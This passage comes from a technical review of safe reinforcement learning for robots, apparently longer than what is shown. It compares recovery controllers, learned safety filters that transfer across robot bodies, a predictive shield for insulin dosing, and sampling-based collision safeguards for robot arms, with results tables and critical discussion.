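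The prior policy also helps the agent learn. In another test, the Point robot had to reach goals half as wide as those its prior policy had trained on. An agent that started from the prior policy learned the task, but one that used it only for emergencies and otherwise started from scratch failed to learn within 200 episodes. A hand-written rule that braked the robot also kept it safe, but learning was slower. A braking rule is also much harder to write for a walking robot, which can fall over if it stops mid-stride.

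### Learning on a real race car

The same researchers then let a remote-controlled race car learn on the track. The car had two inputs, steering and throttle, and received 60 commands a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them or leaving the arena. Delays in the controls and the position measurements made this harder.

The car started with a prior policy from a simulator. Across five seeds, it learned to get roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is direct evidence of safe learning on hardware, although for a small vehicle with only two inputs.

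The car may still have touched a tire. The cost assigned to a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at half the speed counted a quarter as much.

A second trial replaced the simulator-trained prior policy with one trained on recorded data. The researchers collected 25,000 steps on the real car, or roughly ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit. However, the simulator-trained policy drove the car during data collection, so the trial doesn't show how to collect data safely on a new body that has neither a simulator nor a safe controller.

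Researchers also train legged robots on hardware. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) used a four-legged Minitaur robot. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning legged robots in the real world as common practice that generally relies on carefully designed rewards and on policies robust enough to transfer from simulation.

### Handing control to a recovery controller

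In SafeExplorer (July 2026), the designer defines a safe region around the robot's normal upright pose, using its height and tilt. The agent controls the robot inside this region, and a recovery controller takes over outside it and tries to stand the robot up again. The region starts small and grows during training, so the agent gradually has to handle more situations by itself. All of the paper's experiments are in simulation.

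These interventions complicate learning. If the recovery controller spends 20 steps saving the robot, those 20 actions are in the training data, but the agent didn't choose them. Ordinary PPO would adjust the agent's policy as if it had. SafeExplorer instead uses this gradient:

gradient = average of [return × Σ ∇ log π(action | state)], summing only over steps inside the safe region

This works because the probability of a whole episode is a product of the probabilities of each action and each response from the world, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The recovery controller's terms in the sum don't depend on the agent's parameters, so their gradient is zero. The return still covers the entire episode, including any fall during a recovery, so the agent learns to avoid dangerous situations.

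The agent also learns to imitate the recovery controller, but only in recoveries that succeeded.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested a two-dimensional "half-cheetah" with six inputs, an ant with eight, and a model of the Unitree Go1 quadruped with twelve. They used ten seeds and trained for 16 million steps on Go1 and 8 million on the others. For comparison, they adapted two earlier recovery methods, Recovery RL and the method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022). The table gives the average number of falls per training run.

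| Method | Half-cheetah falls | Ant falls | Ant reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 76 | 1,753 |
| Legged Locomotion, adapted | 1,135 | 55,202 | 70 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 1,153 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 1,530 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

These totals include every fall, whereas CRAX's measure ignores any cost below the threshold. PPO fell 255 times as often as SafeExplorer on the half-cheetah, 43 times as often on the ant and 21 times as often on Go1. SafeExplorer was the only method with low totals on all three. CPO did well on the half-cheetah and the ant, but on Go1 it fell more than twice as often as unconstrained PPO. It ended at 0.96 falls per episode, against a limit of 0.05.

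The ratios may shrink because recovery works less well with more inputs or because the recovery controllers differ in quality, and the experiments can't separate the two. The ant's controller was the weakest because its training heavily penalized strong movements, including the ones it needed to regain its balance. It completed 70% to 91% of recoveries in the states where trained policies needed it, compared with 97% to 100% on the other two robots. Imitating only successful recoveries was especially useful for the ant, adding about 2,500 to its reward.

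An agent may still need its recovery controller after training. With recovery switched off after training, the ant still earned a high reward and fell about a tenth as often as one trained with PPO. But Go1's reward dropped without recovery, and its recovery controller was still active for about 5% of steps at the end of training. The researchers therefore treat recovery as a permanent part of the system.

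### The recovery controller's own falls

The totals in the table leave out the falls each recovery controller had while learning to stand, which Daneshmand and colleagues also counted. Adding these falls to the total for a single training run reduces SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO to a factor of 21.3 on the half-cheetah, 2.0 on the ant and 2.8 on Go1.

Dividing PPO's totals by these ratios gives about 180 falls on the half-cheetah, 18,800 on the ant and 6,200 on Go1. Most of the falls therefore happened before the agent started its task. By this count, CPO had far fewer falls than SafeExplorer on the ant and the half-cheetah, though it also earned less reward. SafeExplorer still had the fewest on Go1.

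These early falls do no damage if the recovery controller learns in a simulator, but these experiments did not test whether it would then work on the real robot.

A laboratory can also reuse a recovery controller. On Go1, preparing one took about 5,400 falls, and each training run added 830. Ten runs would total about 13,700 falls, roughly 13 times fewer than the approximately 175,000 for ten PPO runs. This saving applies only to further training on the same robot, because a new body needs a new recovery controller.

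### What a new body needs

| Method | What the designer must supply or check for a new body | What the robot must still learn |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | A cost signal and training settings | The world model and the policy, starting from random actions or existing data |
| ActSafe | Uncertainty estimates that are accurate for the new dynamics | A better model and the policy |
| SOOPER | A safe prior policy, from a simulator or recorded data, and accurate uncertainty estimates | A better model and a better policy |
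| SafeExplorer | A recovery controller, a measure of distance from the normal pose, and the size of the safe region | The task policy |

LAMBDA needs the least preparation, but its robots violated their safety limits while learning. SOOPER and SafeExplorer avoid many of those violations by relying on knowledge of the particular body, so generalizing to a new body depends largely on someone supplying that knowledge. For example, running SOOPER on a humanoid requires a policy that already keeps that humanoid within its limits, and a safe policy for the race car can't be used instead.

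A prior policy or recovery controller can be easier to produce than the final policy. A prior policy can be slow and clumsy as long as it is safe, and a recovery controller only has to stand the robot up. Both can be trained in a simulator. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* argues that some prior knowledge is crucial, because otherwise an agent can learn what is dangerous only through harmful trial and error. Its method, SOOPER, tolerates imperfect knowledge. It stayed safe with three prior policies of differing caution on one Point task, and under random disturbances of up to a quarter of full control strength. SOOPER still needs a prior policy that is cautious enough for the real robot.

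Daneshmand and colleagues claim that their gradient formula works on any platform, but they don't claim this for the complete system, because each robot needs its own recovery controller, distance measure and safe region. This distinction is reasonable because the derivation holds for any fixed recovery controller, even a bad one, but doesn't establish how often that controller will succeed.

A weak recovery controller can be worse than none. In one study, a two-legged walker with weak recovery controllers fell roughly three times as often as with plain PPO and failed to learn its task. The study recommends measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before task training begins. A controller would have to pass this test separately on each new body.

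## Moving a learned safety filter to a robot it was not trained on

If part of what a learned safety filter learns applies to every robot, the filter could save some of the work of preparing a prior policy or recovery controller for each new one. CrossSafe, a filter for two-armed robots that Tabbara and colleagues released in September 2026, is based on this hypothesis. They suggest that robots can largely share the reasoning for detecting an obstacle, recognizing the need to avoid it and choosing a safe movement in general terms. The joint movements that carry out this choice differ because they depend on each robot's links, joints and dynamics.

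### From new tasks to new bodies

In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed an earlier version of this idea, conjecturing that a learned constraint would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. A reward function for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Both of the transfer tests they proposed kept the same robot.

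In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) tested whether a learned constraint transfers to a different robot body. They started with demonstrations from a simulated four-legged Ant that never went more than three units behind the origin. This robot moves backwards more easily than forwards, so an Ant that didn't know the rule would tend to break it. They trained a neural network on the demonstrations to learn which states were off limits, then used it as the constraint while training two other robots, a Point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs.

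Both robots earned about as much reward as an expert that knew the true rule. Two simpler methods for learning the constraint also prevented violations, but they ruled out so many harmless states that the robots earned less than they would have by ignoring the rule. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the transfer to the damaged Ant with ten seeds and again found large differences between methods.

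This rule was easy to transfer because the forbidden area was in the same place for every robot. For the Point robot, Anwar and colleagues also retrained the constraint using only the Ant's position, because the Ant's other measurements had no equivalent on the new body. They therefore selected the shared knowledge by hand. Each new robot still needed its own policy, trained to obey the constraint.

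### A learned constraint can depend on the old body

Demonstrations don't always reveal which rule the expert was following. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider an expert driver who never hits a tree, and so never enters a state in which hitting it has become unavoidable. The demonstrations would look the same whether the driver was avoiding only the tree or all of these states, so the learning program marks them all as forbidden.

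"Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube" proves that, with a perfect solver and demonstrations that cover all the safe states, the learned constraint is exactly the set of states from which failure is inevitable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the same set, which depends on the robot's body. The paper also compares two simulated cars that differ only in how strongly they can change their speed and direction. The constraints learned from about 200 demonstrations per car roughly matched the sets computed by reachability, and the less agile car had the larger set.

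In Kim's braking example, the robot with stronger brakes needs 2.5 meters to stop and the one with weaker brakes needs 5. A constraint learned from the weaker robot would make the stronger one keep twice the distance it needs. Qadri and colleagues also conclude that constraints learned from less agile robots are more restrictive than necessary for more agile ones.

They find that transfer in the opposite direction, from a more agile robot to a less agile one, can work well. A very agile robot can avoid the obstacle from almost anywhere, so its learned constraint is close to the obstacle, and a less agile robot can train a policy that respects it. But this result assumes retraining. If the filter were moved to the less agile robot without retraining and still activated only when the wall was 2.5 meters away, it would intervene too late.

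One proposed solution is to learn constraints from robots with different dynamics and keep only the states forbidden for all of them, which should approximate the obstacle. CrossSafe instead gives one network a description of each robot's body so it can learn a different boundary for each.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes sharing perception and prediction across robots but giving each its own safety module, because stopping distance, footprint and joint limits differ between robots. The disagreement with methods that share the safety filter is about whether a network can infer a new robot's limits reliably enough from a description of its body.

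### How CrossSafe works

CrossSafe represents a robot as a sequence of tokens, which are lists of numbers that a neural network can process. It has one token for each moving arm link and one for each gripper. A robot with six joints per arm has 14 tokens, and one with seven has 16. At each control step, the program does the following:

1. A pretrained robot model called HoloBrain-0 converts camera and depth images into 1,200 scene tokens, each with a position in three-dimensional space. It also produces the link tokens from the robot's pose and the way its links connect.
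2. The program adds 16 numbers to each link token, including the link's velocity, its orientation and its position relative to the base. It divides the position by the arm's reach, so that similar poses on large and small arms give similar numbers.
3. Each link token gathers information from the scene, with a learned adjustment for the distance and direction to each part of it.
4. A safety critic estimates the Hamilton-Jacobi value of the action that the ordinary controller has proposed.
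5. If the value is at least zero, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, a learned safe policy chooses a small angle change for every arm joint, and the ordinary controller makes a new plan from wherever the robot ends up.

The third step is what Tabbara and colleagues call geometry-aware attention. For link i and scene patch j, the weight is:

weight(i, j) ∝ exp(feature match + geometric adjustment)

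Suppose two patches match a link's features equally well, but the network has learned to add 2 to the score of the patch just in front of the link and not to the score of the one far behind it. The nearer patch gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight, or 88% of the total if there are no other patches. The network applies the same learned rule to every link on every robot.

The critic gives each token a safety score, Q_i, and combines the scores with a soft minimum:

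Q = −0.4 · log Σ exp(−Q_i / 0.4)

If 13 tokens score 2 and an elbow scores −0.5, the result is −0.51, so one link in danger is enough to trigger the filter. But the result also depends on the number of tokens. If every token scores 1.08, the result is +0.02 for a six-joint robot with 14 tokens and −0.03 for a seven-joint robot with 16, so the filter would accept an action on the first robot but replace it on the second. The effect is small, but a critic trained only on six-joint arms cannot learn to correct for it.

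The discount factor of 0.9 may be a bigger problem. In the earlier example of an unavoidable crash, where the margin is 1 until impact and −1 afterwards, this discount makes the value negative only in the last six steps before impact, which would give the filter 0.24 seconds of warning at 25 steps per second. A real arm's margin usually shrinks gradually as it approaches an obstacle, which should give more warning, but the low discount factor may still explain some of the remaining collisions.

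### Results on five two-armed robots

Tabbara and colleagues tested CrossSafe in simulation on five robots and five tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting bread in a basket. They placed a drink carton in the robot's path and used an ordinary planner that did not account for it. They counted a collision whenever the carton touched the robot or an object the robot was holding.

They trained five filters, leaving out a different robot each time, and ran 50 episodes for every combination of filter, robot and task. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision and the percentage in which the robot completed its task. Each robot's success rate is an average over the five tasks.

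| Robot (joints per arm) | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: in training | Collisions: held out | Success: no filter | Success: in training | Success: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper (6) | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 29.2 |
| Franka-Panda (7) | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| ARX-X5 (6) | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| UR5-WSG (6) | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
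| Aloha-AgileX (6) | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 23.7 | 29.4 |

On robots it had never trained on, the filter prevented more than a fifth of collisions on average, and the success rate fell by only about three percentage points. This is evidence of zero-shot transfer, and Tabbara and colleagues believe it is the first for a single learned filter of this kind. But these robots still collided in half of their episodes. For comparison, *EmbodiSteer* (2026), which uses each robot's own geometry, reduced collisions on two real arms from 58 in 60 trials to 4 in 60.

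The average also combines very different results for different robots. ARX-X5 and Aloha-AgileX account for about 80% of the total reduction in collisions on held-out robots, while Piper collided more often with the filter than without it. Aloha-AgileX avoided many collisions but almost never completed its task, so its filter acted more like an emergency stop than a useful safeguard. The averages are more encouraging without Aloha-AgileX. The held-out collision rate on the other four robots fell from 63.5% to 51.2%, and the success rate rose slightly, from 34.3% to 35.8%.

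Franka-Panda, the only robot with seven joints per arm, is the most direct test of a change in action dimension. Its collision rate fell by 5.6 points, or 14 fewer collisions in 250 episodes. One task, placing a container on a plate, accounted for eight of those 14. Success rose from 8% to 58% on that task but fell on the other four. The filter can operate on a seven-joint arm without retraining, but the evidence that it makes the arm safer is weak.

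The results also suggest that training runs vary a lot. UR5-WSG and ARX-X5 both collided less often when they were held out than when the filter had trained on them. Excluding a robot's data should not make that robot safer, so differences of several points may come from chance or from the particular mix of training robots. Each of the five filters was trained only once, so it is impossible to separate these explanations.

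Success rates can also be misleading, because a robot can hit the carton and still finish its task. Without a filter, ARX-X5 collided in 82% of its block-stacking episodes and succeeded in 72%, so it did both in at least 54%. The published results don't include the rate of success without collision, which would be more informative.

### What the new robot still has to supply

Tabbara and colleagues did not train the filter on the held-out robots, but they acknowledge that HoloBrain-0's image and robot encoders, which they kept unchanged during training, may already have been trained on those robots. A stricter test would use a robot that was new to both the filter and the encoders.

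CrossSafe also needs a description file for the new robot, from which it calculates link positions, link movements and joint speed limits. It learns from other robots which situations are dangerous, but uses the new robot's file to determine how a joint command will move each link.

The experiments provide some evidence that this physical information matters. Another version received only the position and orientation of each gripper, and output gripper movements instead of joint movements. It reduced held-out collisions to 53.8%, but success fell to 16.7% and the average contact force rose from 180 to 247 newtons. This version also used a different pretrained model, so the missing information about the robot's links may not be the only cause.

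The evidence for CrossSafe's two additions is mixed. On Franka-Panda, removing the geometric adjustment, the 16 extra numbers or both made the robot collide more often than it did with no filter. Averaged over all five held-out robots, however, the collision rate was 49.7% without the extra numbers and 49.8% with them. The version without either addition had a collision rate of 51.5%, but it completed 35.0% of its tasks, compared with 29.4% for CrossSafe.

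Running the filter on a real robot would require faster computation. One full calculation took 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor used in the experiments, but the controller needs a new command every 40 milliseconds. Simulation avoids this problem because it can pause until each calculation finishes. Tabbara and colleagues list hardware tests and a formal guarantee as future work.

### Do more training robots help?

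Tabbara and colleagues report that safety filters transfer better to new robots when they are trained on more robots. Filters trained on four robots had an average collision rate of 49.8% on new robots, compared with 54.4% for filters trained on one. The standard deviation across the five filters in each group was about 8 percentage points, so the 4.6-point difference is not convincing by itself.

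Comparing the two kinds of filter on the same held-out robot removes some of the variation:

| Held-out robot | Collisions with one training robot | Collisions with four training robots |
|---|---|---|
| Piper | 45.8 | 56.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 67.8 | 60.4 |
| ARX-X5 | 59.5 | 40.0 |
| UR5-WSG | 63.9 | 48.4 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 34.8 | 44.4 |

The first column averages four filters, each trained on a different robot. Training on four robots helped on three of the five held-out robots and hurt on the other two. The average improvement is smaller than its standard error of about 6 points, so the true effect could be substantial or zero.

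The amount of data also differed. Before training, the researchers recorded 20 trajectories for each robot on each task, so a filter trained on four robots started with 400 trajectories and a filter trained on one started with 100. Both then collected new episodes at the same rate. Any benefit from training on four robots could come from the variety of bodies or from the larger initial dataset. Starting a single-robot filter with 400 trajectories from its one robot would separate these explanations.

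The experiments also compared training on one robot with training on four, but didn't test two or three. Even if the improvement is real, these results can't show whether it continues with each added robot or how many robots would bring collisions down to an acceptable level.

### When the body is a patient's

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies a similar problem in simulated diabetes care. An agent recommends insulin doses and meals to keep a patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Every patient has the same limits, but insulin sensitivity and absorption vary, so a safe dose for one person may be dangerous for another. The agent can't observe these differences directly.

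One study trained eight safe learning algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian, on three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups. For each combination, the agent trained on one patient and then treated nine others without retraining. Training episodes lasted one day, and tests lasted seven days.

The main measure was the percentage of time glucose stayed in range, with a target of more than 80%. The last column below shows the results with a shield, a safety filter that checks recommendations before the patient receives them, averaged over the three types of treatment.

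| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 86.9 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 79.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 83.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | 79.1 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the target on the training patient, and none met it on new patients. CPO's time in the safe range fell by 10.6 percentage points, which is about two and a half hours a day. On a separate risk index that gives extra weight to dangerously low glucose, all seven were below the limit of 5 on the training patient and above it on new patients. PCPO already performed badly on the training patient, so its lack of a drop isn't evidence that it generalizes.

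The shield works by predicting what each likely recommendation would do to the patient's glucose over the next two hours or less. It has a shared set of basic response curves, G₁ to G_K, and fits a personal weight to each one:

predicted change = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_K G_K

The weights are those that best fit the patient's recent data, with a small penalty for large weights. The shield's model therefore adapts to each patient, while the policy stays the same.

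To allow for prediction errors, the shield discourages any action it predicts will take glucose below 80 mg/dL instead of 70. Kwon and colleagues proved that if the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5% of the time, for example, an action that passes this check will keep the patient above 70 with at least 95% probability over the prediction period. The protection is limited because the shield makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out. It also pauses the predictive check when glucose is already between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

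The shield returned CPO, CRPO, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO to roughly their performance on the training patient. CUP, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian improved but just missed the 80% target. These comparisons are approximate, because the unshielded scores in the two sets of results differ by up to three points. The largest gains, about 14 points for both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, were for type 2 patients with insulin pumps. For type 2 patients without pumps, the shield made glucose more variable under three of the algorithms, even though it slightly increased time in range.

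A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it back up. The predictive shield could do little for PCPO because it can only choose among actions that are likely under the policy.

These results support sharing the rule while adapting the response to each body. But the patients all had the same kinds of measurements and available actions, so they are more like robots with different motor strengths than robots with different numbers of joints. The shield also needed data from each new patient. A new robot could provide similar data only after it started moving, when it might already need protection.

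### Filters for legged robots

Researchers have tested safety filters for legged robots under many conditions, but rarely on a robot with a different body. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tests a filter on uneven ground, with noisy sensors and under unexpected pushes, always on a model of the four-legged Unitree Go2. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses one humanoid, the Unitree G1, and includes fine-tuning for obstacle avoidance in the real world. Moving a filter from simulation to hardware can therefore require extra training even when the robot's design stays the same.

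*Modular Safety-Critical Control of Legged Robots* (Tosun and Samur, 2023) says that its filter for preventing falls could be moved to any other legged robot with little effort. The filter combines learned estimates of the terrain with equations for the robot's dynamics. A new robot would need its own equations and a controller that can already walk, so the claim is mainly that the filter can be recomputed for each robot.

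Task policies have transferred across a wider range of robots than safety filters have. *X-Nav* (2025) trained several expert navigation policies on different groups of wheeled and four-legged robots, then combined them into one policy that worked on unseen robots without retraining. This shows that navigation skills can transfer between very different bodies. However, X-Nav has no separate safety filter, so it doesn't test whether knowledge of danger can transfer independently of the task.

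*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) has the most promising design for sharing a filter between legged robots. The "all" in the title refers to different controllers and environments, since every test used one robot model, the four-legged Unitree Go1. The filter models the robot and its walking controller together as a simple car on a flat plane, with a position, a heading, and commands for forward speed and turning. It ignores the legs and treats any difference between predicted and actual movement as a disturbance.

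The researchers computed exact Hamilton-Jacobi solutions for 1,000 random layouts of obstacles and trained a network to reproduce them from laser scans. During use, the filter compares the robot's recent movements with the car model to estimate how large the disturbance could be. If the robot slips or follows commands poorly, the filter leaves more room. Because the network makes errors, the researchers also added a safety margin of 0.49 meters, which keeps the chance of overestimating the value by more than that amount below 1%. A limit of 0.1% would have required a margin of 0.99 meters.

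The network's training does not depend on the Go1 having four legs. A two-legged or wheeled robot that accepts the same commands could in principle use the same filter if its speed limits and tracking errors fall within the range covered in training. A wider robot would also need larger clearances. Lin, Peng and Bansal did not test any of these cases, but they changed the walking controller, which alters how the body responds to the same command. The filter may be portable because it represents the robot's state by position and heading, but these contain no information about balance. It can therefore steer a robot around a wall but cannot detect when the robot is about to fall.

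## Safeguards computed from each robot's own geometry

A learned filter such as CrossSafe has to estimate a new robot's limits from experience with other robots. For collisions, a program can instead calculate each arm's limits from the arm's description file and the positions of nearby objects.

The calculation is difficult because it takes place in the robot's configuration space, the space of its joint angles. For a seven-joint arm, this space has seven dimensions and each pose is a point in it, but a plain box on a table becomes a region with a complicated shape. *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space* (Werner, Cohn and colleagues, 2024) describes exact maps of such regions as intractable for robots with many joints. However, a computer can check thousands of individual poses for collisions in the time it takes to solve one of the optimization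 problems that earlier methods relied on. X-Safe, the safeguard that Beaudin and colleagues built, adapts this sampling approach.

### How X-Safe corrects a movement

For each movement that a controller proposes, X-Safe does the following:

1. It draws a box around the current joint angles that contains every pose the arm could reach in one step. In one experiment, each joint could move by at most 0.015 radians, or just under one degree.
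2. It picks random poses inside the box, adds 28 more around the current and proposed poses (four per joint), and checks them all for collisions.
3. If too many collide, it searches the line between the current pose and a colliding one for the last pose that is still free. It places a flat boundary there and discards everything beyond it.
4. It repeats this with new samples until few enough collide, for up to 12 rounds. The remaining region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces.
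5. If the polytope passes the test, X-Safe shortens the proposed movement without changing its direction. If not, it moves the arm towards the polytope's center, defined as the point farthest from the nearest face.

The correction in the last step is:

safe movement = proposed movement × (distance to the polytope's edge) / (distance to the box's edge)

Both distances run from the current pose in the direction of the movement. Suppose the polytope ends after 0.006 radians and the box after 0.015, a ratio of 0.4. A proposed movement of 0.010 radians would leave the polytope, and X-Safe shortens it to 0.004. But it also shortens a movement of 0.005, which would have stayed inside, to 0.002. So the arm slows down near obstacles even when the controller's proposal is safe.

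The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues moves an unsafe action only as far as the boundary. Beaudin and colleagues avoided this because it would leave the arm operating very close to collision, where a learned policy often performs poorly.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns the polytope's volume. Let ε be the largest fraction of the polytope that may be in collision, and δ the acceptable chance of being wrong:

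probability that (colliding volume / total volume) > ε is at most δ

Beaudin and colleagues set ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.005, so when a polytope passes the test, they can be 99.5% confident that at most 2% of its volume is in collision.

The test counts collisions among M random poses and accepts the polytope only if the colliding share is at most (1 − τ)ε. With τ = 0.5, that is 1%, half the permitted fraction. If more than 2% of the polytope is really in collision, a sample this clean is unlikely, and Werner and colleagues prove that its probability is at most e^(−Mετ²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the number of samples required:

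M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ετ²) = 2 × 5.30 / (0.02 × 0.25) ≈ 2,120

The paper on X-Safe lists M = 1,024 samples, less than half of what its formula requires. With that many, the formula supports a confidence of only about 92%. The formula is conservative, though, and by an exact binomial calculation the chance of wrongly accepting a bad polytope in a single test is at most 0.8%. But X-Safe may run up to 12 tests for one movement, and each could wrongly accept a bad polytope. The algorithm therefore makes δ smaller in every round, which raises the requirement to about 2,320 samples in the first round and 4,310 in the twelfth.

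X-Safe may draw more samples than its paper implies. The paper's table lists 1,024 "particles", which is Werner and colleagues' term for the number of poses to refine in each round. Their algorithm draws either that many samples or the number needed for the guarantee, whichever is larger. If X-Safe draws only 1,024, its guarantee is weaker than stated.

The number of joints doesn't appear in the formula, so a 14-joint robot needs no more samples per test than a seven-joint one, but it does need more computation to find a polytope that passes. On a ten-core processor, one of Werner and colleagues' algorithms took 0.8 seconds to build a region that was 99% free of collisions for a single arm among shelves, and 43 seconds for a pair of arms. X-Safe's regions are much smaller, so these times don't apply to it directly, but its computation is also likely to take longer for two-armed robots.

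### Why 2% of the volume is not a 2% chance of collision

If the arm chose its next pose uniformly at random from the polytope, the chance of a collision would be at most ε + δ, or 2.5%. But a useful policy doesn't choose poses uniformly. If the colliding 2% lies beside a can that the arm is supposed to pick up, a policy that reaches for the can might enter that part of the polytope almost every time.

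Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes uniform choice. They consider this assumption reasonable because the arm takes only one action from each polytope and because it collided less than 2% of the time in their experiments. The collision rate is the stronger reason, since a policy can favor the same dangerous corner in every new polytope even when it takes only one action from each.

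The assumption also becomes less realistic as the number of joints grows. If a polytope is shrunk to half its size in every direction, towards the current pose, the smaller copy contains (1/2)² = 25% of the original volume with two joints, but only (1/2)^7 = 0.8% with seven. So for a seven-joint arm, nearly every pose in the smaller copy could be in collision without exceeding the 2% limit, and only about eight of 1,024 random samples would land there. X-Safe's corrections shorten movements, which makes the arm more likely to stay in the smaller copy.

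Real obstacles are unlikely to fill such a region, because the arm's current pose is already free. The 28 extra samples also help, since they surround the poses that matter most, but they aren't part of the proof.

For a sequence of n movements, the chance that at least one polytope has too many collisions is at most nδ. This bound reaches 100% after 200 movements, so it gives no guarantee for an episode of a thousand.

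X-Safe also considers only joint positions and assumes that the arm can follow each small correction. In Kim's experiments, robots with momentum often collided when a safeguard ignored their braking distance. A heavy or fast arm could need a larger margin than a lighter or slower arm of the same shape.

### X-Safe and RAIL on the same task

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter filter. It takes the next 8 or 16 actions of a learned plan and calculates a volume that contains all the space the arm will sweep through, including between control steps. The arm proceeds only if this volume is clear and a separate planner can find a safe way to stop afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the stopping plan it already has. The arm therefore always has a safe way to stop, provided that the object positions, the arm model and the assumed acceleration limits are correct.

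Beaudin and colleagues compared the two safeguards on a simulated Franka Panda arm that had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another. The same learned policy proposed the movements with both safeguards. They evaluated X-Safe over 200 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

| Safeguard | Successful episodes | Steps in collision | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps |
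| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 steps |

X-Safe almost eliminated collisions and reduced success by seven percentage points, compared with 20 for RAIL. X-Safe's collision rate is 0.02% in the paper's text and 0.04% in its table, both far below 2%. At 0.04%, the 200 episodes would contain about 85 colliding steps. The paper doesn't report how many episodes included a collision, so these steps could be a single long contact or dozens of short ones.

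RAIL did better on this task when its developers, Jung and colleagues, tested it. They recorded no collisions, and success fell only from 78% to 68%. RAIL's guarantee should prevent collisions if its assumptions hold, and Beaudin and colleagues don't explain why their version collided. X-Safe's lead over RAIL therefore depends on one group's comparison.

The success rate without a safeguard is also misleading, because the policy had learned to push clutter out of the way. Jung and colleagues separately counted the episodes that succeeded without breaking any safety rule. Their filter raised this rate from 58% to 68% with one learned policy but lowered it from 62% to 58% with another, so the benefit depends on the controller as well as the robot.

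The arm used X-Safe's backup movement in only 4% of steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a simple stop, the success rate fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

### Hardware tests on a second arm

The second arm was a real UFactory xArm7. Beaudin and colleagues trained a camera-based policy on 100 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task, then put a cylinder in the arm's usual path. They ran each condition 25 times. The policy succeeded in 64% of runs without the cylinder and 52% with it, and the arm hit something in every run with the cylinder. X-Safe eliminated the collisions, but success fell further, to 44%.

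The drop from 52% to 44% is a difference of two runs, which could easily be chance. The reduction in collisions is much too large to be chance, although 25 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%. X-Safe also slowed the arm, raising the average time of successful runs from 54 to 97 seconds. Most of the remaining failures happened because the policy kept pushing towards the obstacle while the backup movement pushed away from it.

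Moving X-Safe to the xArm7 required few changes. The researchers doubled the learned policy's maximum movement per joint to 0.03 radians and added a safety margin on the real arm. These tests show that the method can work with different links and joint limits, but both arms have seven joints, so the tests don't show whether it can work with a different action dimension.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) now describe the scope of *Any-Body Guard* more modestly. In an earlier version, they promised "Universal Safeguarding for Manipulation Policies" and demonstrations on "diverse embodiments". The current title refers to robot arms, and the abstract specifies two embodiments.

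### Adding a joint: EmbodiSteer

*EmbodiSteer* provides better evidence about action dimension because it covers nine simulated arms with six or seven joints. Its policies learn only how a gripper should move, from demonstrations that involve no arm. The same policy can therefore direct any arm that carries the gripper, but it has no information about where the arm's elbow will go.

The policies are diffusion policies, which start with a random movement and refine it in 16 steps. After each step, EmbodiSteer works out the corresponding joint angles and pushes any part of the arm that is too close to an obstacle away from it. It chooses the correction Δq that disturbs the gripper least:

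Δq = b · H⁻¹g / (gᵀH⁻¹g)

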